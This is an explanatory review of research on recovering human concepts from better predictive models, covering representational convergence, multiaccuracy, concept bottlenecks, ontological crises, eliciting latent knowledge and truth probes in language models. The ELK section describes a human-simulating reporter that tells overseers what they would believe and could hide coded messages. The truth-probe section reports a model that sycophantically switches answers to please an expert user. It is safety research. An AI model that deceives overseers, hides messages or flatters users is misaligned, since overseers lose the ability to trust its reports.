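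These results suggest that a coarse concept such as "vehicle" is more likely to appear in both vision and language models than a fine one. But concept recovery involves a legible model and a better model of the same data, so comparisons between two vision models or two language models are closer to the problem. Agreement is much higher in those comparisons, even about fine distinctions. For example, six language models ordered the captions within each ImageNet class in nearly the same way, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

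### Shared data or a shared world?

Even real agreement between networks may come from shared training data rather than the structure of the world. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested this by varying how much training data two models shared while keeping the architecture, the task and the amount of data the same. CKA, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, rose steadily with the overlap on both familiar and unfamiliar types of test data. Network width didn't change, so it can't explain the increase.

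Such an experiment is hard to run on the largest models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that training data cannot be completely independent at this scale, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world remains an open question. It notes that vision and language models at least have little data directly in common. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they mostly photograph and write about things they already have words for. Two networks could therefore converge on human concepts even if a network trained on raw sensor readings would learn very different ones.

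This matters more for predicting future models than for finding human concepts in today's models. If networks inherit concepts from human data, those concepts may become harder to find when networks learn mainly from their own experience, as AlphaZero did.

*Representation biases* (2025) suggests that networks' representations may match mainly on the features that are easiest to learn. These features can dominate the activations without being the most important to the network's calculations. Consistent with this, Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only the three strongest patterns in the activations, and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Two networks could therefore have a high agreement score and still represent a subtle concept in completely different ways.

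*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that measures of agreement between networks can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Like probes, these measures can't distinguish a representation of an exposed king from one of a failure to castle if the two usually occur together.

### Do larger language models recover more?

Colour gives a more direct test of a human concept. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. The earlier study also found that the resemblance increased as models became larger and better at modelling which words occur together.

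Huh and colleagues explain this with a measure of how often two things occur together, compared with chance:

similarity of a and b = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealized world, certain networks learn activations whose similarities equal, up to a constant, the logarithm of how often two things occur together divided by how often they would by chance. For example, if two colours each make up 10% of a collection, chance would put them together in 1% of neighbouring pairs. If they are together in 3%, their similarity is ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.1. If every event in that world produces exactly one picture and one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues also calculated this measure for colours in photographs and got roughly the same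 arrangement of colours as from text.

They acknowledge that the real world isn't like this. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully captures a solar eclipse. Colour may also be an unusually favourable case, because people write about colours as they see them. A language model can then learn the human arrangement of colours from text, even if a model of light could be good without it.

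Koepke and colleagues checked whether the broader trend had continued in newer language models. They fitted a line to the models in the original study and used it to predict how well recent ones would agree with DINOv2. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the predictions were worse than guessing the recent models' average agreement, with r² between −1.75 and −0.58. Agreement had stopped rising, both with all four sizes of DINOv2 and for language models that had no further training after learning to predict text.

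On a test of text prediction, however, the earlier trend still held to some extent, with an r² of 0.49. That test is the closest to a log score, so the trend may have weakened without ending. Agreement may also be unable to rise much further until vision models improve too, a possibility Koepke and colleagues did not test.

Agreement between language models also varies with the stage of processing. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.875 between models' activations before they reach a decision and 0.274 afterwards. The comparison with random weights makes the higher figure hard to interpret. But if the contrast is real, human concepts that describe the input should carry over from one language model to another more reliably than concepts that describe what the model does with it.

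## Does adding human concepts to the better model improve its predictions?

Adding a human concept seems to help a well-trained model very little if the concept can be calculated from the model's inputs. The clearest improvements come when a model is used on data unlike its training data, or when an expert knows something that the model was never given. Few studies have measured the gain from a single named concept, so most of the evidence is indirect.

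### Adding a concept to a classifier

Let p(x) be a classifier's probability that White will lose from chess position x. Let the outcome y be 1 if White loses and 0 otherwise, and let c(x) be 1 when White's king is exposed and 0 when it is safe. To add the concept to the classifier, convert its probability to log odds and add a multiple of c(x):

new log odds = ln[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] + λc(x).

A positive λ raises White's predicted chance of losing in every exposed-king position and leaves the other predictions unchanged. As the log odds for one position rise, its log score changes at a rate of y − p(x). The slope of the average log score at λ = 0 is therefore

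E[c(x)(y − p(x))],

where E stands for the average over the data. Some λ can improve the score unless this slope is zero. This is the maximum-entropy argument applied to the data feature "White's king is exposed and White loses". A slope of zero means that the classifier's average prediction over the exposed-king positions is correct, so it implies the concept.

Suppose White's king is exposed in 20% of positions. The network gives White a 70% chance of losing in half of those and a 30% chance in the other half, but White loses 80% and 40% of the time. The network ranks the two groups correctly but underestimates White's chance of losing by ten percentage points in both. The slope is positive (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so adding exposure will help. The best λ is 0.481, which moves the two predictions to 79.1% and 40.9%. The log score over the exposed-king positions rises from −0.611 to −0.587, and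 the score over all positions rises by 0.0048.

The gain depends on how common the concept is. If a yes-or-no concept applies to a fraction q of cases, and the classifier's average prediction for those cases is off by e, the best λ gains at least 2qe². This follows because the slope starts at qe in size and shrinks by at most q/4 per unit of λ. In the example, this minimum is 0.004. For a concept that applies to one case in a thousand, correcting an error of 30 percentage points might gain only about 0.0002.

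The same calculation connects two grades of recoverability. Many networks compute their final log odds as a weighted sum of the activations in the last layer. If a linear probe can read c(x) exactly from that layer, adding λc(x) has the same effect as changing the output weights. If training has found the best possible output weights, no λ can improve the score on the training data. On that data, such a network therefore implies every concept that a linear probe can read exactly from its last layer. This guarantee doesn't cover concepts that the probe can read only roughly, or only from an earlier layer.

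### Searching for concepts that would help

Researchers in machine-learning fairness call the same condition multiaccuracy. A classifier p is multiaccurate for a collection of functions if the average of c(x)(p(x) − y) is within a small tolerance of zero for every function c in the collection. When the functions mark groups of people, the predictions must be right on average in every group, even if the groups overlap.

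*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) gives an algorithm that enforces this condition on a classifier without access to its internals. A simple learner, such as a shallow decision tree, searches for a function of the input that correlates with the classifier's errors. The algorithm shifts the predictions according to that function, much as λc(x) does, and then repeats the search. Each shift improves the log score, so the process must end, and it stops when the learner finds no correlation above the tolerance.

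They tried it on a network they had trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities to classify faces as male or female. On a second collection of photographs, the network misclassified 23.1% of women but only 0.7% of men. Seven rounds of correction reduced the error rate for women to 11.3% and raised the rate for men to 3.2%, while the overall rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%. On a smaller collection with a better balance of sexes and skin colours, the overall error rate fell from 9.9% to 3.9%, and the rate for dark-skinned women fell from 39.8% to 12.5%.

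The learner had no labels for race or skin colour. Yet the photographs it scored highest in its first round on the balanced collection were all of women, and in its second round they were all of dark-skinned women. The search for better predictions had again found groups that people have names for, just as the search for spelling features found "-ly" and "-ing".

In most of these tests, the learner used a separate encoding of the photographs. When it used the activations of the classifier's own last layer instead, the error rate on the balanced collection still fell to 4.3%. The last layer therefore contained information that could have corrected the network's mistakes. Training should have left few mistakes that could be corrected this way on the original celebrity photographs. The most likely explanation is that the new photographs differed from them in ways that made the old output weights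 unsuitable. But a change of data can't be the only cause, because Kim and colleagues also report improvements for a network that predicts people's incomes, where the corrections used data from the same source as the training set.

### When training makes the concept redundant

A network can satisfy multiaccuracy while making errors that cancel. For example, it might predict a 90% chance of losing in half of the exposed-king positions and 30% in the other half, when the true figure is 60% in both. Adding exposure alone then doesn't improve the score. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that also allows c to depend on the network's prediction. If c is 1 when the king is exposed and the network predicts a loss, and this happens in 10% of positions, the average of c(x)(y − p(x)) is 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.03. Because this average isn't zero, exposure can improve the score when combined with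 the network's own output.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best network of a given size usually meets this stricter condition for every concept that a much smaller network can compute. Suppose a network with n units makes errors that correlate with a concept, and a network with k units can compute that concept. Attaching the small network to the large one gives a network with roughly n + k units and a lower loss. If the best network with n + k units is hardly better than the best one with n, the original network can't have been close to the best for its size.

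This argument fails only at sizes where a few extra units would greatly reduce the lowest possible loss. There can't be many such sizes, because the squared error of a probability lies between 0 and 1, so the lowest possible loss has a limited distance to fall. The theorem says that, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, any network whose squared loss is within ε of the best for its size satisfies

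|E[c(y − p)]| ≤ √(α + ε)

for every c, with values between −1 and 1, that a k-unit network can compute from the input and the prediction. Błasiok and colleagues extend the result to other losses, including the one that corresponds to the log score.

There can be many exceptions. To limit the left-hand side to 0.01 for a concept that takes 100 units to compute, α can be at most 0.0001, which allows up to 1.02 million exceptional sizes. Even at the other sizes, a network's average over the exposed-king positions could be wrong by five percentage points, because those positions make up only 20% of the data. Błasiok and colleagues reply that a size chosen at random from a large enough range is unlikely to be an exception, and that a small penalty on size removes all exceptions.

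The theorem is the best available reason to expect a large, well-trained network to imply simple human concepts that nobody has checked one by one. But it applies only to networks close to the best for their size, and nobody has proved that ordinary training finds such networks. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that optimization automatically produces fairness. The theorem also does not cover concepts that take a network of comparable size to compute.

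### Stockfish's hand-built evaluation

Stockfish's developers kept the program's hand-built evaluation function for about three years after they added a neural network. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced the network in August 2020. The day the network was added, a developer combined the two evaluations. According to his note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), the program would use the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, and the hand-built function otherwise, because the network was slower on most computers.

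In 3,168 fast games, the combination gained 17.6 Elo points over the version that always used the network, which is equivalent to scoring 52.5% against it. The result is copied in the forum thread *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)*. The test was designed to stop as soon as the evidence was strong enough, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* reports a speed increase of up to 10%.

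By the summer of 2023, the advantage had almost disappeared, and the developers removed the hand-built function. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each. Removal lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35 ± 1.1 Elo points in one test, 1.74 ± 1.0 in another and 1.70 ± 0.9 in the third. Even in the test with the largest loss, the version without the function scored 49.7%. The function made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. By then, the program used it only when a large difference in material had nearly decided the game, and its speed mattered more than its mistakes. The developers expected even this benefit to shrink in longer games.

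These figures are weak evidence about whether chess concepts would improve the network's predictions. The combined program used one evaluation or the other for each position, whereas the combined model in the theorem adds them together. Elo also measures playing strength rather than prediction. A fast but inaccurate evaluation can win more games because it lets the program examine more positions. A correction that raised the evaluation of every position by the same amount could improve the log score without changing which move looks best.

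The developers had also hoped that the hand-built code would provide further inputs for the network or the search. According to the note on its removal, this idea "did not materialize", but the note doesn't describe any attempts. A simple, direct test would be to convert the network's evaluations into winning chances, add a multiple of the old king-safety score to the log odds, fit the multiple on one set of games, and compare log scores on another. The small weight of king safety in regressions on the network's output doesn't show whether adding the score would improve predictions, because that depends on whether the score correlates with the network's errors.

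### Do experts add information to an algorithm?

A person's judgement can take the place of c(x). Economists do something similar when they ask whether one forecast makes another redundant. They fit the regression

outcome = a + b₁ × (model's forecast) + b₂ × (expert's forecast) + error.

If b₂ is zero, the model's forecast encompasses the expert's, meaning no weighted sum of the two predicts better than the model's forecast alone. If b₂ isn't zero, including the expert's forecasts improves the prediction, even if they are much worse than the model's on their own.

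Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain how a poor forecaster can still be useful. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. An algorithm is given the exact value of X but no information about U. An expert can tell only whether each quantity is positive or negative. The algorithm may predict much better than the expert, but she knows something about U that no algorithm could learn from X alone.

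Alur and colleagues tested whether this happens in emergency departments, where doctors must decide which patients with bleeding in the stomach or intestines to admit. A standard aid, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

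By this standard, the doctors did slightly worse than the score. They admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. They admitted 99% of the patients with such an outcome, but their decisions were correct for only 55% of all patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of the patients with such an outcome and been correct for 60% of all patients. A threshold of 7 would have been correct for 79% but missed more than a quarter of the patients who needed care.

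Alur and colleagues tested whether the doctors nonetheless knew something extra by pairing patients with identical values for all nine facts. If the doctors had no other useful information, swapping their decisions within a pair should be as likely to improve the results as to worsen them. Among 1,000 pairs, a swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 cases and better in 2. In the other 956, the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision for both. The researchers also swapped decisions at random throughout the data 1,000 times, and the swapped decisions never did as well as the doctors' real ones.

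The test shows that the doctors had additional information, but not how much it would improve the predictions. It affected only 44 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted nearly everyone. Admitting a patient may also influence the outcome. Alur and colleagues consider this a limited problem here, because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure. The problem is harder to avoid for college advisers, whose help is supposed to change how students do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to their decisions and treats a positive result as necessary for showing that they target their help skilfully.

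### Better use of the same inputs, or new information?

The nine facts were identical for the paired patients, so the doctors must have used other information to distinguish them. For example, they may have known whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. This isn't part of the Glasgow-Blatchford score, and it may be missing from some patients' records.

A concept calculated from a model's inputs can never pass this test. For example, king safety can't distinguish two identical chess positions, because their kings are equally exposed. A spectator who knows that White has ten seconds left could easily pass the test if the network's only input is the board. The medical result is therefore strong evidence that people can add information to a model, but it is no evidence that their concepts can improve a model that already has the relevant data.

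To test for a better use of the same inputs, one can match patients by the algorithm's prediction instead of by its inputs. Alur and colleagues mention this as a special case. The expert could then pass because she has new information or because she makes better use of the old. Running both tests helps to separate the two explanations:

- If she adds nothing to the prediction, the model already accounts for what she knows.
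- If she adds to the prediction but not to the inputs, the model has missed a pattern it could have learned. Adding her concept might help, and so might more training.
- If she adds to the inputs, the model needs new data, such as a question about blood thinners.

The maximum-entropy argument doesn't distinguish between the last two cases. It shows only that a true constraint can improve the model if the model violates it. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem applies only to the second case, because a network can't compute a concept from information missing from its inputs. For example, training a larger network on the nine facts would not have revealed which patients were taking blood thinners.

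### Predicting only through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models make predictions through human concepts alone, rather than adding those concepts to everything a network has learned. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. One part of the model predicts the concepts from the input, and another part, often a weighted sum, predicts the outcome from the concepts. For example, a model might identify a barn swallow by first detecting blue wings and other named features.

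Such models are usually less accurate than ordinary networks because the chosen concepts leave out useful information. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to detect what is missing. It gives the example of someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. She expects that moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. But someone who goes deeper below the surface of a round Earth gets closer to both. Depth, which isn't among her concepts, makes the relationship between the two distances look inconsistent.

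Their method looks for the same contradiction in a network. It compares the directions of two known concepts with the directions of features that a sparse autoencoder has found, giving more weight to directions that affect the prediction. If a feature is similar to two known concepts that are opposed to each other, it may represent a missing concept. In 50 simulations, the measure of this contradiction was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one, while a version that ignored the prediction task couldn't distinguish them. The method can therefore suggest that a concept is missing, but a person still has to work out what it is.

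### What a side channel restores

Another remedy is a side channel, which lets additional, unnamed information bypass the concepts. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) note that models with side channels often match ordinary networks in accuracy, whichever concepts they use.

A model of this type is close to the combined model in the maximum-entropy argument, since it has both the human concepts and whatever else the network can extract. If the concepts contained information that ordinary networks failed to learn, such a model should beat those networks rather than match them. The comparison is rough because it uses accuracy instead of the log score, but it suggests that the concepts do more to make the model understandable than to improve its predictions.

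Restored accuracy doesn't prove that concepts were missing, either. Concepts can determine an answer that no weighted sum of them can give, such as whether two days had the same weather. A side channel can then help by supplying a combination of concepts, such as "both days are wet". Debot and Marra found this effect in models that add two handwritten digits. When the final step was a weighted sum, the models either relied completely on the side channel or were very inaccurate, even though the two digits determine the answer.

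To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra replace the channel's contents with something that doesn't depend on the input, then count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, and some used the side channel even when the concepts were sufficient and the final step was flexible enough to combine them.

In a model that judges whether the person in a photograph is young, penalizing reliance on the side channel reduced accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights had belonged to unnamed quantities in the side channel, but with the penalty, large weights moved to concepts such as grey hair. A model may therefore make little use of a human concept partly because of how it was trained, even when a nearly equally accurate model could rely on that concept heavily.

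### Concepts taken from the trained network

A bottleneck might also lose accuracy because people chose concepts that the network never learned. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, avoid this by starting with the network's own internal features. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary image classifier.
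2. Show a language model ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask it to name the difference.
3. Have the language model label about 1,000 images for the presence or absence of each named concept.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels from the activations, and a weighted sum to predict the class from the concepts.

The third step is necessary because a name is only a guess about what a feature detects. The new layer learns to predict the language model's labels for the named concept instead of passing on the original feature.

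The table compares the results with those of the original network and two methods that use a language model to propose concepts in advance. LF-CBM matches the proposed concepts to the network's activations, while VLG-CBM uses an object detector to label them in images. All three bottlenecks were limited so that, on average, five concepts were enough to account for 95% of the total contributions to a class's score.

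| Model | Birds (200 species) | Skin lesions (7 types) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the network (De Santis and colleagues) | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Proposed concepts, VLG-CBM (modified) | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
| Proposed concepts, LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Using concepts from the network recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the original networks were still 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate. In the MIT News article *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, De Santis acknowledges that uninterpretable models still perform better.

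The new layer was also better at predicting its own concepts. On the bird photographs, it gave a higher score to an image with the concept than to one without it 90% of the time, compared with 62% for VLG-CBM and 50% for guessing. Some of the concepts proposed in advance can't be detected in a photograph, such as "warm to the touch" for skin. The labels came from automatic systems, so these percentages don't show that a person would agree that each concept was present.

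Some of the accuracy may also have come from leakage, in which a concept's predicted value carries information unrelated to the concept's name. Small variations in this number can reveal the class. With enough concepts, a weighted sum of their values can reconstruct most of the network's original activations, whatever the concepts are called.

To measure leakage, De Santis and colleagues replaced the concepts with random words. The original VLG-CBM almost matched the ordinary network on birds with either real concepts or random words, even when it used only one or two per prediction. It looked for each concept only in images of the classes associated with that concept, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the class. The version in the table looks for every concept in every image, which removes this shortcut.

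De Santis and colleagues' own method was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five per prediction, but about equally accurate with either when it used ten or more. Allowing more concepts narrows the accuracy gap with the original network, but the accuracy is then no longer evidence that the predictions depend on what the named concepts mean. Even with few concepts, the random-word models did much better than chance, so some of the 73.7% accuracy on birds may also be due to leakage.

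The remaining gap has several possible causes, including the limit on the number of concepts, information lost by the autoencoder, and poor names or labels. Some methods also discard information deliberately. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also takes concepts from a trained network, but uses a language model to remove those that are hard to see or that describe only the background. If the network had been using the background to recognise birds, removing those concepts would make the bottleneck less accurate, but might make its predictions more reliable on photographs taken elsewhere.

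## Can people rely on a concept recovered this way?

People can rely on a recovered concept in cases similar to those where they have checked it. Nobody has a method that guarantees the concept is reliable in other cases, and people most need a better model's help in cases they can't check themselves.

A reliable concept would let a person state a goal or ask a question in human terms while using the better model's predictions. The widget company's manager could ask whether green widgets will run out, or tell an automated ordering system to make sure they don't. Both require translating the model's variables into hers. A mistake in the translation could go unnoticed, because the model's predictions would remain accurate.

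### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered an agent whose programmers defined its goal in an ontology they understood. If the agent later adopts a more accurate ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms, but a quantum ontology might not refer to atoms. The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, but de Blanc objects that they care about the room, and that the agent might manipulate the sensors.

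His proposal is to translate the new states into old ones. Let U be the utility function, which gives a value to each state of the old ontology. A map φ turns each new state s into a probability distribution over old states o. The value of s is then

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o),

where the sum runs over all old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second map, from old states to new ones. Translating a new state into the old ontology, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state and using the new model, and the two models should agree about what the agent's sensors will show. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the total.

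He tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It starts with a model in which the corridor has four locations, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten searches, φ matched each end with the same end in the old model, the second location with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. φ split the middle location almost evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal has a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

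Other goals would translate less cleanly. If the programmers had wanted the agent to stand at the second location, the same φ would give the new middle location a value of 0.503, even though they had never considered a middle location.

The method also can't distinguish old states that behave alike. Suppose a coin lies under the corridor floor, where the agent can turn it over but never see it. The programmers want it heads up. A map that swaps heads and tails fits just as well as the correct one, so the agent might aim for tails. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. The method also needs a list of each model's states, which a neural network doesn't provide.

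### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

With a neural network, people would usually have to learn the translation from labelled examples. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this might fail, using the example of an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. A learned predictor uses a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the actions if the diamond looks safe.

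Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, but the predictor would have to account for the trick somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge. They have no formal definition of "knowledge", but one sign of it is a feature of the computation that improves the predictions because it reliably tracks a fact.

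The obvious solution is to train a readout, which they call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The training examples would be videos for which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would fit these examples:

- A direct translator works out where the diamond is from the predictor's own variables.
- A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would say.

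The two reporters agree wherever people's answers are correct. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish them, because every new label fits both. They disagree only when a theft is hidden too well for people to notice, and nobody can label those videos reliably.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If labellers missed a hidden theft in 10 of 1,000 videos, a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator would match 990. Collecting a hundred times as many labels at the same error rate would raise the translator's apparent errors to 1,000, which would be even stronger evidence for the simulator, the wrong reporter.

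The same thing could happen with a chess probe trained on club players' judgements of whether a king is exposed. In positions too subtle for those players to judge correctly, the probe might predict their judgement rather than the network's assessment. The probe controls described earlier would not detect this, because the labels are the players' judgements.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

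Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if they can find any possible situation, even an unlikely one, in which training would still produce a human simulator.

Some remedies improve the labels. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the videos. This person would know about tricks that an ordinary observer would miss, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would give wrong answers. But the reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who considers every trick a person could think of. The reporter would then fail only on tricks that depend on facts no person understands.

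AI assistants could teach people more of those facts, but training a network to discover useful patterns may take far fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people, so people might never understand all the patterns that networks learn. A more radical proposal is to search for the changes to people's own model of the world that would make their predictions most accurate. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people who adopted it would no longer know how to label the videos.

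Other remedies keep the labels but change which reporters training favours. Many people proposed such remedies in a contest, for which Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. The table gives the main ideas from the original work and the contest.

| Remedy | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize complicated reporters | A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, translating it may be even more complicated |
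| Penalize slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's calculations | Working out what a person would think may be quick |
| Penalize reliance on the last stages of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished video | It may be clear that people won't notice a theft before it is clear whether one will happen |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | A simulator needs only a video, which any predictor can supply | A simulator could check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
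| Penalize inconsistent answers about different videos | A simulator considers each video separately | A reporter could learn to give false answers that are consistent |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | A simulator can't distinguish a real diamond from a perfect picture of one | A reporter could choose at random among the stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | True answers contain useful information | A reporter could hide a code in its answers to questions that people can't check |
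| Require similar answers for similar activations | A simulator's answer changes abruptly when a trick becomes too fast for the camera | A small change in the activations could describe a very different world, as adding "not" to a sentence does |

One winning proposal, by Abram Demski, resembles the swaps researchers use to test whether a network uses a concept. Demski proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's activations that changes the reporter's answer to one question, rerunning the rest of the prediction, and checking the reporter's answers to other questions. Changing a direct translator's answer about the diamond would require changing a variable that the predictor uses to produce the video, while changing a human simulator's answer would require changing the predicted video. The prize meant that the proposal had survived the counterexamples published by then, not that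 it solved the problem.

The counterexamples show only that these remedies could fail. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that simple training on easy questions would produce a direct translator, since the predictor already represents what is happening. Christiano put the chance that some solution works in every case at about 50%. The closest evidence on how reporters behave in practice comes from language models.

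### Probes for truth in language models

Researchers train truth probes on statements they have labelled true or false. But a language model learns from human text, so it may compute what people would say as well as what is true, and a probe could detect either.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes two of the encouraging early results. In 2022, Burns and colleagues separated true statements from false ones without labels, by looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. This avoids copying mistakes in the labels, but people's beliefs about a statement and its negation are usually opposite too, so the direction could still track what people believe. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found linear directions for truth that worked across topics and sentence structures. They found these directions in activations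 that they had already shown to influence the model's output.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a result closer to the vault problem. In 2024, Mallen and Belrose studied "quirky" language models and found that linear probes could recover correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong. So a probe can do more than repeat the output, but this result doesn't show what a probe would do when the people who label the data don't know the answer.

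More recent studies have tested how far such probes generalize. They score a probe by how often it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

Poulis and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of four language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer. But the probes on layers four to ten scored close to 0 on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They probably detected whether the city and the country matched, which "not" doesn't change. Probes on the middle layers also worked on negated sentences.

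The probes did worse on statements that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on claims about five cities. It scored 0.57, whereas a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about the harder claims that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. That failure is harder to interpret because the study did not check the model's outputs, and the model may not have computed the answers.

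Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the directions that the probes found. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were nearly perpendicular. But the question sometimes improved the probes' scores. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on simple facts without it and 1.0 with it.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements by adding typos, changing the word order, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered text, so a low score couldn't be due only to a probe's failure to generalize. On simple, unaltered statements, the probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored at least 0.96. In all the model families tested, scores fell as the language model assigned the text a lower probability, and larger Llama models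 may have been less robust than smaller ones. Scores also fell for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. Some of the decline may be harmless, since bad typos and translations can make a statement ambiguous, but a truth probe that works only on clean English has limited use.

**Statements that depend on the user.** In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using five types of truth, such as definitions, facts about the world, and facts within fiction. Probes trained on one type worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on two new tests.

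In one test, a user with impressive credentials stated a belief about a science question, and the model changed its answer to agree. Ying and colleagues treat this as lying because the model had given a different answer before. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so a probe that rates the new answer as true might correctly reflect a change in the model's assessment.

In the other test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because these statements violated the user's expectations. With these labels, a probe for literal truth would score close to 0 and a probe for meeting the user's expectations close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they didn't consistently track either.

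A single probe trained on all the data sets did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that language models contain a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one type of statement. However, the general probe can't be tracking literal truth alone, because its training labels mark a true statement as honest in most data sets but as a lie in one.

The general direction was also less useful for changing a model's behavior. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers shifted activations along various truth directions and measured the odds of the correct answer against a wrong one. Shifts along specific directions raised these odds by about 5% on average, while shifts along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The researchers could decode truth along the general direction, but found no evidence in this test that the model used it to produce true answers.

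Ying and colleagues can predict almost perfectly (r² = 0.98) how well a probe will transfer to a new type of statement. They compare the probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the new type, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. But this requires labels for the new type, so it can't predict how well a probe will transfer to statements that people are unable to label, which is the case that Christiano and colleagues worry about.

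### Concepts that split, merge or disappear

A probe or an ontology map always produces a translation, even if the better model has no exact counterpart for the concept. Sometimes a concept splits, as "jade" did when it turned out to cover two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A collector's goal of owning jade still makes sense, since either mineral would satisfy it, but no translation can determine whether she would want both once she knew the difference.

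Concepts can also merge. Someone who thinks that the morning star and the evening star are different objects might want to visit only one of them. Both are Venus, so no journey would satisfy that goal. In de Blanc's method, Venus would be like the middle of the longer corridor, a single new state divided between two old ones.

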